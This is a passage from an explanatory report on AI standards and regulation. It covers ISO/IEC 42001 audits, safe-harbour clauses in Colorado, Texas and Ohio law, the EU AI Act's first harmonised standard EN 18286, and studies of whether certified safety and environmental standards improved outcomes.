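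The participants interviewed by McCormack and colleagues did discuss standards directly, but mostly in relation to audits. Eleven of the 15 saw a lack of AI-specific standards for trustworthy AI. They may not have heard of ISO/IEC 42001, or may have found it too general. Their experience was largely with ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, and they described audits that checked whether documents existed more than whether they were any good. Some auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report, so the company had a chance to influence it. Employees' bonuses often depended on goals such as certification, which gave the staff who supplied the evidence a financial reason to make sure the company passed.

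This is some of the most direct testimony on how symbolic adoption happens, and ISO/IEC 42001 has the same kind of audit. The evidence is thin, however, because only two participants, both in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve a company, and the study did not compare their accounts with audit files. Two participants wanted certificates based on measurements, and three thought that ISO standards were no longer sufficient without technology that assesses AI systems in real time. Companies would find it much harder to satisfy such checks with paperwork.

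Participants expected more from the law than from voluntary commitments, but not much more. They thought companies tend to do the minimum the law requires. Seven considered fines or orders to stop an activity at least somewhat helpful. But five worried that fines were too low or ineffective, and some said companies treat fines as an acceptable risk. Several preferred a ban on the offending activity, because a company would find lost business harder to absorb than a fine.

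## Colorado and Texas: laws that reward following a framework

A legislature can give companies a stronger reason to follow a voluntary document than most customers can, because it can protect them from penalties. Lawyers call this protection a safe harbour. The law states a duty, names a standard or framework, and gives companies that follow it a defence or a presumption that they met the duty. Colorado named both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 in a law of this kind in 2024, and Texas passed a narrower version in 2025. Colorado has since replaced its law with one that names neither document.

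Suppose a property company uses software to score rental applicants, and the state accuses it of discriminating against older people. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the company took reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. Under an affirmative defence, the company has to prove that it met certain conditions. If it does, it isn't liable even if the software did discriminate.

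### NIST's framework

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the framework itself, so it is a government framework and not a consensus standard. The framework's four functions would give the property company the following work:

- **Govern:** managers decide who is responsible for the software and who can stop its use.
- **Map:** the company works out what the software is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
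- **Measure:** staff test for those problems, including bias, and record the results.
- **Manage:** the company decides which risks to act on and whether to keep using the software.

NIST does not set a limit on acceptable risk. The company could find that the software rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones with the same finances, judge the gap tolerable and write down why. It could then argue that it had followed the framework. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit either, but a company that follows it can show an outside auditor's certificate as well as its own records.

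### What Colorado's 2024 law offered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies that develop or deploy "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or health care, or was a substantial factor in them. The act named the two documents in two places.

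The first applied to deployers, the companies that use a system. They had to run a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" the guidance in NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. Whether a programme was reasonable also depended on the company's size, the systems it used and the sensitivity of its data. Small deployers were exempt under certain conditions.

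Following a framework helped a deployer only indirectly. The programme was one of several duties, along with yearly impact assessments, consumer notices and a yearly check that each system was not discriminating. A deployer that fulfilled all of them gained the presumption of reasonable care, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone would not have been enough for the property company.

The second place was an affirmative defence, open to developers and deployers. A company had to prove two things:

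1. It had discovered and cured the violation through feedback that it encouraged, through adversarial testing or red teaming, or through an internal review.
2. It otherwise complied with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or with one that the attorney general had designated.

The act joins these conditions with "and". The law firm Manatt's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High Risk AI* describes them as alternatives, which makes the defence look much easier than it was. The defence clause also joins NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 with "and", although the rule on risk programmes uses "or". A company with only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might therefore have had to show that it followed NIST's framework as well.

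The first condition was more likely to change engineering. The property company would have had to look for the bias, find it and fix it, which would leave a test result and a changed product. The second condition would mostly have added documents. But the defence applied only when the attorney general enforced the act, and a rejected applicant could still sue under other discrimination laws.

### Why Colorado dropped the references

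Colorado's law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025, after businesses complained that it was complex and that they were not ready, lawmakers delayed it until 30 June 2026, according to an update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). The law was then challenged in federal court, which temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, as Scace reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

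On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the state's earlier AI law and names no framework or standard. It removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirements for risk programmes and yearly impact assessments (Mondaq, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, 2026). Once lawmakers no longer required a risk programme, they had less reason to name a framework for judging one.

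The new law focuses on transparency. The property company will have to tell applicants that it uses the software and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain the software's role. Where commercially reasonable, it must also offer a review by a trained person who can overrule the software and does not simply accept its score. This could change the product, because the reviewer needs to understand the main factors behind each score. If the company breaks the law, it will usually have 60 days to fix the violation after the attorney general notifies it. Complying with the new law will not excuse violations of other laws.

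The repeal takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so as the two acts are worded, the old references came into force on 30 June 2026 and remain law until the end of the year. But only the attorney general could enforce them, and he confirmed that he would not do so that summer while the new law was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). Companies have therefore had almost no opportunity to plead the defence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending legal challenge by the AI developer xAI could delay the new law's start.

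Colorado will at least collect some evidence about the new approach. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office filed, how many companies got time to fix a violation and how many missed the deadline. This reporting requirement expires at the start of 2030, so there will probably be two reports. Most of the violations in them may be missing notices, which are easier to fix than biased models.

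### The narrower clause in Texas

Texas's HB 149, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly prohibits intentional misuse of AI. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove that intent.

A company is not liable if it discovers a violation through feedback, testing such as red teaming, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. An internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework. The profile, a companion to NIST's main framework, covers systems that generate text, images and other content. Rental-scoring software may not be generative, so the property company would probably rely on the main framework or on ISO/IEC 42001, which the law does not name.

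Lawyers disagree about this clause. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* presents compliance with the profile as a defence on its own, while Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* makes the defence depend on a risk review that uncovers the violation. The second reading fits the text better, because the words "an internal review process", which end the sentence about the profile, would otherwise have no purpose.

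On that reading, following a framework gains a company little, because a company that finds the problem by red teaming doesn't need one. The attorney general must also give every company 60 days' notice and cannot sue one that fixes the violation, documents the fix and changes its policies in time. The framework clause therefore matters most for violations that a court considers impossible to cure, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each.

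The Texas clause is also weaker than Colorado's in that it requires the company only to discover the violation, whereas Colorado required the company to cure it. A court might still expect a fix. The clause also fits awkwardly with a ban on intentional conduct, since managers who meant to discriminate would already know about the violation. It would mostly help a company whose staff had broken the law without management's knowledge.

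It is unclear whether any company has relied on the Texas defence. Many disputes could end within the 60-day notice period, so a lack of court cases would be weak evidence of whether the law had worked.

Federal action could still limit such laws. When Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149, Congress was considering a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Office of the Texas Governor mentioned the proposed ban in its signing message. Congress later dropped the ban from the bill. President Trump then issued an executive order challenging state AI laws, and Lowenstein Sandler describes the order as a complication for Colorado. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and the Texas law took effect on schedule.

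### Ohio's earlier safe harbour

Ohio has rewarded companies for following cybersecurity frameworks since 2018, which gives it a much longer record than the AI laws. The idea came from a 2012 data breach at the insurer Nationwide that compromised millions of records. Investigations lasted five years, and the settlement talks kept returning to the unanswered question of what counts as reasonable security. Ohio's attorney general convened a group of experts, who proposed giving businesses an economic reason to improve their security instead of trying to scare them, as Curtiss recounts in *Carrot Beats Stick* (2026).

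The protection applies to a company that, at the time of a breach, had and followed a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* (2018). If the company can prove this, the defence bars tort claims (civil claims for harm) alleging that poor security caused the breach (Troutman Pepper, 2021).

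| | Colorado's 2024 act | Texas's HB 149 | Ohio's 2018 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects against | The attorney general | The attorney general | Tort claims over data breaches |
| Framework condition | Comply with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an alternative | Substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile, or an alternative | Reasonably conform to a listed cybersecurity framework |
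| Other main condition | Find and cure the violation | Find the violation through an internal review | Comply with the company's own written programme |

According to Curtiss, Ohio's drafters wrote "conform" instead of "comply" because the frameworks were too generic for strict compliance. NIST's AI framework is generic too, yet Colorado and Texas used forms of "comply". The framework doesn't specify how much testing for bias is enough, so a court would have to decide that if the property company claimed the defence. The case would probably depend on expert witnesses and on how well the company had kept its records.

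The Colorado and Texas laws also referred to the latest version of NIST's document. This keeps the laws up to date without new legislation, but it lets a federal agency change what a company must do to qualify for a defence under state law. If NIST removed its guidance on bias, a company could qualify with less work.

Other states copied Ohio's approach to cybersecurity. Curtiss counts six with such laws before 2025, and Texas added one that year for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. The protection varies by state. Connecticut's law, for example, shields companies only from punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish a defendant.

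### Did the Ohio law change what firms do?

A search found no study that measured whether Ohio's law improved security. The nearest evidence comes from neighbouring Indiana, where a 2020 attempt to pass a similar law failed. For *Defining “Reasonable” Cybersecurity* (2023), Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis emailed a survey to more than 3,000 organisations there and received 197 complete responses, a rate of about 6%.

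About 30% of respondents said their organisation used an outside framework for security decisions, and another 34% were unsure. The share was 48% among organisations with more than 50 employees and 17% among smaller ones. The true shares are probably lower, because larger organisations were overrepresented and people who care about security were more likely to reply. Still, the survey suggests that a substantial minority of organisations will follow a framework without a legal reward.

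The survey could have served as a baseline. If researchers had asked the same questions in Ohio before and after November 2018, they could have compared the change there with the change in Indiana. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) applied this method to laws that make companies tell people when a breach exposes their data, and found no decrease in breaches. Safe harbours work through a different incentive, so the result doesn't show that they fail too, but it is a reason not to assume that a plausible security law works. The Ohio law's effect might also be hard to detect among national companies, because its defence covers only claims brought in an Ohio court or under Ohio law.

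Supporters of safe harbours have a reasonable case even without such a study. A list of accepted frameworks gives a small company a clearer starting point than a vague duty of "reasonable" care. Shackelford and colleagues favour Ohio's law partly because it offers several frameworks, and they blame the failure in Indiana partly on a bill that accepted only one. Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security called the approach "a promising model" in Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick*, though his organisation publishes one of the frameworks Ohio accepts.

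The main objection is that many companies will be rewarded for what they already do. If 30 of 100 companies already follow a framework and a new safe harbour persuades ten more, the law protects 40 companies, 30 of which have changed nothing. Under a law like Ohio's, the customers of all 40 may lose the right to compensation after a breach. Whether that loss is justified depends on how much the ten improved, and customers gain nothing if those companies only wrote a policy.

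Insurers already offer a more specific incentive. Almost half of the Indiana respondents had cyber insurance, and about 48% of those said their insurer required security measures, most often staff training and automatic software updates. It is much easier to check whether a computer installs updates than whether a company reasonably conforms to a framework.

Legislators can make it harder for companies to qualify for a safe harbour through paperwork alone. Utah denies its defence to a company that knew of a threat and failed to act within a reasonable time, if the threat then led to a breach. A similar rule for AI would deny protection to the property company if its own tests had shown that the software was biased against older applicants and it had kept using the software unchanged.

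## The EU AI Act and its first harmonised standard

The EU's AI Act also rewards companies for following standards, but only standards that the European Commission has requested and approved. The Act entered into force in August 2024. It will require companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to meet rules on data quality, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, gained legal effect in October 2026. The high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, partly because the other standards are late.

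### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated "essential requirements" in general terms and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. The European Commission set out how a standard fills such a gap in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. There are five stages:

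1. **Request.** The Commission asks recognised standards bodies to write standards and lists the legal requirements these should cover. For AI it asked CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology.
2. **Drafting.** The two bodies' joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the text. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote. Anyone can comment on the finished draft during a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies then vote.
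3. **Assessment.** The Commission compares the text with the Act and with its own request.
4. **Citation.** If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. **Legal effect.** Article 40 of the Act then gives companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

This presumption, like the one in Colorado's 2024 law, moves the burden of proof to public authorities, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions. A company can comply with the Act without following the standard, but it then has to show that its methods are good enough.

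After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still object that it does not fully satisfy the law, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

The assessment stage could do the most to change engineering practice. The Commission assesses standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. Much of ISO/IEC 42001 would fail these criteria because it lets each company set its own limit on acceptable harm. An AI standard that met all the criteria would resemble the product performance standards that AI ethics has so far lacked.

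If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was "aware and concerned" about the delays but had no plans to write any, because standards reflect technical knowledge and a consensus between industry and society. It said it might issue guidance in the meantime and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. But the Commission has less leverage over the two private standards bodies if they do not expect it to replace their work.

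### Forty-one months from request to citation

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the planned Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Commission officials review all the drafts |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaces its request with one based on the final Act |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt fast-track measures |
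| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, and the EU postpones the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025) dates the first request to May 2023. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists EN 18286 as adopted on 12 July 2026 and legally effective from 14 October under Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval to June, perhaps because the vote came before formal adoption.

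The process took 41 months from request to citation and produced only the first standard in the set. The Commission's final review took only about three of those months. The other 38 exceed the 18 to 36 months that ISO gives for developing one of its own standards.

This count is a little unfair to the committee, because the Commission made its first request more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts were writing technical rules for a law that could still change. Citation came about 26 months after the Act entered into force.

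In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission and its Joint Research Centre reviewed the drafts against the checklist. They criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

By October 2025 the committee was so far behind that CEN and CENELEC changed its procedures. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for the main standards. Even on this faster schedule, the standards would have come after 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

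The Commission had asked for standards in ten areas:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after sale
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the rules

EN 18286, which covers quality management, was the first standard that CEN and CENELEC approved for the Act, so the other nine areas still had no approved standard in July 2026. The logging standard, for example, was a draft that month, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026).

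The quality management standard came first, which is unhelpful for engineers. It can require a company to have a procedure for testing its software, but the standards that could specify what the test should measure, those on datasets, accuracy and robustness, are unfinished.

### The 2026 postponement

An EU regulation postponing the high-risk rules entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The first of those rules would have applied six days later.

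| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Lawmakers gave their reasons for the delay in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. Keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than lawmakers thought justified.

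Late standards helped to delay a binding law, though they were not the only cause. Companies that dislike the high-risk rules gain from the delay, whether or not anyone on the committee intended it. The new dates are fixed, so the rules should apply in December 2027 even if some standards are still missing.

The regulation also clarifies a grace period that could discourage engineering changes. A company that sold a model of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

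Suppose the hiring software goes on sale in November 2027 and its maker later discovers that it scores older applicants too low. Fixing the problem might count as a significant change, which would require the whole product to comply with the Act. The maker would then have a financial reason not to fix it. This incentive may be weaker for companies that retrain their models every few months, since they would fall behind competitors if they froze a design for long.

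### What EN 18286 requires

Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 is a management system standard. It covers how organisations providing AI systems in any sector make sure their products meet requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle.

The standard mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which lists what a provider's quality management system must contain. For the hiring software, the maker would need, among other things:

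- a strategy for complying with the Act
- procedures for designing the software and checking the design
- tests before, during and after development, with a stated frequency
- procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data
- a risk management system
- a plan for monitoring the software after sale
- a procedure for reporting serious incidents
- a description of what managers and other staff are responsible for

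Some of this work would be new to a company that tests only before a release. But the list sets no limit on how many qualified applicants the software may wrongly reject. Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, and the presumption of conformity covers only those requirements. A regulator could therefore accept that the maker's quality management is sound and still find the software too inaccurate.

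EN 18286 also fits awkwardly with the Commission's own checklist, under which requirements should concern the product. The Commission had little choice, because Article 17 itself regulates how a company organises its work.

For hiring software, no outside auditor has to confirm that the company follows the standard. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may currently need an outside assessment. Providers of the others assess themselves. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has less legal weight in Europe, but it requires an auditor's visit. A company that wanted to adopt EN 18286 only on paper would therefore face less outside scrutiny at first, though regulators could later investigate and penalise it.

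Small companies may not need to follow the whole standard, because the 2026 regulation lets all small and medium-sized enterprises use a simplified form of quality management that was previously open only to microenterprises.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard could have saved the committee time, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable. The Commission compared it with Article 17 and found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. The Commission prefers international standards where they fit, and agreements between the standards bodies allow CEN and CENELEC to adopt them in full.

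ISO management system standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice means uncertainty about whether an organisation will reach its objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and focuses on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

The two definitions can lead to opposite decisions. Say a flaw in the hiring software causes it to reject 300 qualified applicants a year, and fixing the flaw would cost €200,000. The company estimates a 2% chance each year of a lawsuit that would cost it €1 million:

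expected loss to the company = 0.02 × €1,000,000 = €20,000 a year

If the company considers only its own finances, it will probably leave the flaw in place. Under the Act's definition, the harm is what happens to the 300 applicants, and it is just as serious if none of them sues.

The gap is narrower in practice than the definitions suggest. An impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 would also cover the applicants, and a company can make treating them fairly one of its objectives. The Act sets no numerical limit on risk. It requires the provider to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the unfinished standard on risk management will have to explain how. If that standard lets each company set its own limit, European providers will have much the same freedom as under ISO/IEC 42001.

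Companies that already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse some of their records, but the Commission's decision creates more work for those that sell high-risk systems in the EU. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules and a code of practice that gives no presumption of conformity.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that estimated the committee's membership from online profiles, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that the public should know who writes harmonised standards, relying on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The group asked for the experts' affiliations,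 the names of consultants' clients, minutes of meetings, and rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission replied that the 2024 ruling covers a standard only once the Official Journal has cited it. It added that a draft has no legal effect and that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. But the Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that have become part of EU law. By its own reasoning, these have included EN 18286 since October 2026, although that standard is on sale as a PDF, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

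The Commission also opposed applying its expert-group rules to the committee. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of technical knowledge. This is a good argument against excluding industry, but a much weaker one against publishing participants' names and employers. IEEE already requires such disclosure from its participants. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, by contrast, participants who use information from meetings may not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent.

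The two sides also disagree about who is on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory put the share of companies and consultancies at 55%. The Commission cited a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. In its results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

Some of the gap may come from the categories, since a self-employed consultant could count as a "consultancy" in one tally and an "independent" in the other. Neither method is reliable, because people choose what to put in an online profile and whether to answer a questionnaire. The Commission could not settle the matter, because the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers on the committee, but the Commission told the Ombudsman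 that it had no official statistics on whom the members represent.

Influence also depends on how much time people can spend, and on that the evidence is mixed. Four organisations have a formal role in European standardisation and receive EU grants for all their standards work, including AI:

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Part in the AI committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
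| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness group |

A representative of small firms led the group responsible for EN 18286. ANEC's experts contributed to the standard from the beginning, and CEN-CENELEC presents the result as a stronger safeguard for consumers. This evidence counts against the idea that a few large companies dictated the text. Determining how much each participant shaped it would require the minutes and successive drafts that Corporate Europe Observatory asked for.

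In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that important questions about transparency remained (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extended to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked her team to meet the Commission and find out whether it had legal means to require more openness.

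Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their work. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and suggested how. The decision does not oblige CEN and CENELEC to publish who their experts work for.

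The fast-track measures of October 2025 made membership more important. CEN and CENELEC asked the committee to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments". If the result of the public enquiry was positive, there would be no final vote. Comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version of the standard.

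This saves time but removes an important check. Suppose a disability organisation points out during the enquiry that a draft on accuracy does not require separate tests for speech recognition users with a stammer. The committee could normally correct the text before the final vote, but under the fast track it could publish the draft uncorrected, and the Commission could cite it. Companies could then benefit from the presumption until the next version was ready. Choosing experts who are already active also favours those whose employers can spare them.

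CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional, temporary, and a balance between speed and inclusiveness. They had consulted the four organisations, and the enquiry would stay open to everyone. The Commission can still refuse to cite a poor standard. Its review matters more than usual because it would be the last chance to require a correction before the standard took legal effect.

### How to tell whether engineering changes

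CEN-CENELEC, which produced EN 18286, introduced it with the sentence "This standard changes everything" and expects harmonised standards to help turn regulation into "usable engineering practice". Both statements are predictions. Citation in the Official Journal is formal adoption, the third of the five levels of evidence. The standard will have little legal force until December 2027. Some companies may change their testing earlier, since products they are designing now could go on sale after that date. Others may wait for the standards on accuracy and datasets, because a test procedure built now might not match them.

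Because of the postponement, makers of hiring software will have to meet the high-risk rules from December 2027, but makers of AI safety components for medical devices will not have to until August 2028. Researchers could compare how much testing changed in each group between those dates. Medical device makers already work under strict product laws, so the amount of testing would differ from the start, and some of them will prepare early, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

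Release dates would be easier to collect than test records. If an unusual number of hiring products went on sale in the autumn of 2027 and their makers then left the designs unchanged, the companies would most likely be using the grace period to avoid the rules. Researchers would look for an effect of the standards in the test records of makers that kept redesigning their products after the deadline and accepted the Act's requirements.

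## What older certified standards did to pollution, injuries and quality

In older fields, researchers can already compare certified and uncertified sites, because public agencies have long recorded pollution violations and workplace injuries at both. The standards they have tested include ISO 14001, which covers the environment, OHSAS 18001, which covered safety at work, and ISO 9001, which covers quality. Like ISO/IEC 42001, these standards specify how an organisation should manage a problem without setting a limit on it. In the better studies, certified sites usually improved somewhat more than others. Members of a chemical industry programme without outside audits did not improve more than non-members.

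### A worked example with injury rates

The figures in this example are invented. They show annual injuries per 100 workers in two groups of factories, before and after one group gets a safety certificate.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that got certified | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Factories that did not | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

Afterwards, the certified factories have 1.5 fewer injuries per 100 workers than the others. Of that gap, 1.0 existed before anyone was certified and is a selection effect. Subtracting one group's change from the other's, as in the earlier example on bias testing, gives the standard's own contribution:

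effect = (3.0 − 4.0) − (4.5 − 5.0) = −0.5

Without the standard, the certified factories would presumably have improved as much as the others, to an injury rate of 3.5. The standard therefore prevented about one injury in seven.

Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose the more dangerous factories get certified because their customers insist on it, and their rate falls from 6.0 to 5.0 while the other factories' rate again falls from 5.0 to 4.5. The effect is still −0.5, but the certified factories look more dangerous than the rest.

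The calculation overstates the effect of certification if factories seek it after an unusually bad year, since their injury rates would probably have dropped anyway. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two groups over several earlier years. The comparison is more believable if their injury rates moved in parallel.

### Safety at work

Certification bodies from 15 countries developed OHSAS 18001, which came into effect in 1999 and later became the basis for ISO 45001. The best evidence that OHSAS 18001 made workplaces safer comes from the United States. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data on individual workplaces. The workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones.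 To remove this selection effect, the researchers matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to seek a certificate, then compared how each group changed.

Certification reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by an estimated 24%. For a workplace with ten injuries and illnesses a year, a 20% reduction would mean about two fewer.

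This study has most of what research on AI standards lacks: certification dates, outcomes from before and after certification, a comparison group, and injury data that the certification bodies did not collect. Its main weakness is that employers report the injuries themselves. A certified workplace might record fewer minor injuries without becoming safer, or record more because it keeps better records.

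The results of a Spanish study are often less favourable to the standard. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019) used a government survey in which interviewers asked managers at 5,147 companies about accidents over the previous two years. The researchers classed 1,898 of the companies as certified.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Not certified |
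|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The researchers conclude that certification is "only loosely related" to better safety, partly because it explained so little of the variation between companies. Their statistical model accounted for less than 5% of the variation in minor accidents, even with sector and size included. But accidents at any one company depend heavily on chance, so a standard could prevent a fifth of them and still explain very little of that variation. The certified companies had 13% fewer minor accidents and 37% fewer serious ones, differences not obviously smaller than the American estimate. However, neither difference was statistically significant in the simple comparison, and the survey covered only one period, so it can't show whether certification reduced accidents or safer companies were more likely to become certified.

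The difference in deaths was the only one of the three that was statistically significant, but it may come from very few accidents. The study appears to average each company's own rate, so one death at a firm with two employees would count as 500 per 1,000. Across 1,898 certified companies, that death would add 0.26 to the average, and two such deaths would account for most of the 0.59.

Some companies may also have been wrongly counted as certified. The 37% certification rate seems high for a sample in which more than a quarter of the companies had fewer than ten employees, and the researchers checked managers' answers against outside data only where possible. Such errors would make the certified and uncertified groups look more alike than they were.

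The Spanish study is more informative about which companies get certified. Sectors with more minor and serious accidents had a larger share of certified companies. Construction had about 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, and 45% of its companies were certified. In public administration and education, which had 18 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, 29% were certified. This is consistent with the American finding that safer workplaces seek certificates, because that finding comes from comparing similar workplaces. A construction company can be safer than its competitors and still be far more dangerous than a school. Within Spanish construction, certified companies had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified ones had 186, but the certified companies were also larger, and larger companies tended to have fewer minor accidents.

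Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also review earlier studies, which had mixed results. Studies of 211 American manufacturers, 149 Spanish firms and 37 Croatian companies found that certified companies had better safety. Two studies that found no clear improvement covered only four companies in Colombia and six in Iran, far too few to detect a 20% reduction.

### What is known about ISO 9001

ISO 9001 is the oldest and most widely used of the three standards, and its most relevant outcome here is safety. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues report that Levine and Toffel (2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies and found that injury rates fell slightly among those that adopted the standard. One explanation they give is that a manager who writes down how each job is done may notice a dangerous step and remove it.

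This suggests that a management system can have benefits outside its official subject. It does not show that the companies' products got better, since a factory can make the same faulty product with fewer injuries. To test whether quality improved, researchers would need to compare defects, returns or recalls before and after certification.

### Compliance with clean air rules

ISO 14001 requires a site to review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibility and correct problems, but not to show that it breaks the law less often. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tested whether certified sites did break the law less often.

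The study covered 3,709 American industrial facilities that were major sources of air pollution, of which 151 had a certificate by December 2001. The outcome was the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a facility as out of compliance, either for an air pollutant or for a procedural condition of its permit. Such a listing is fairly serious, because regulators usually issue a warning and take several further steps first.

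Certified facilities were not a random group. Those with a middling compliance record were the most likely to join, as were those with more inspections. Potoski and Prakash therefore worked in two steps:

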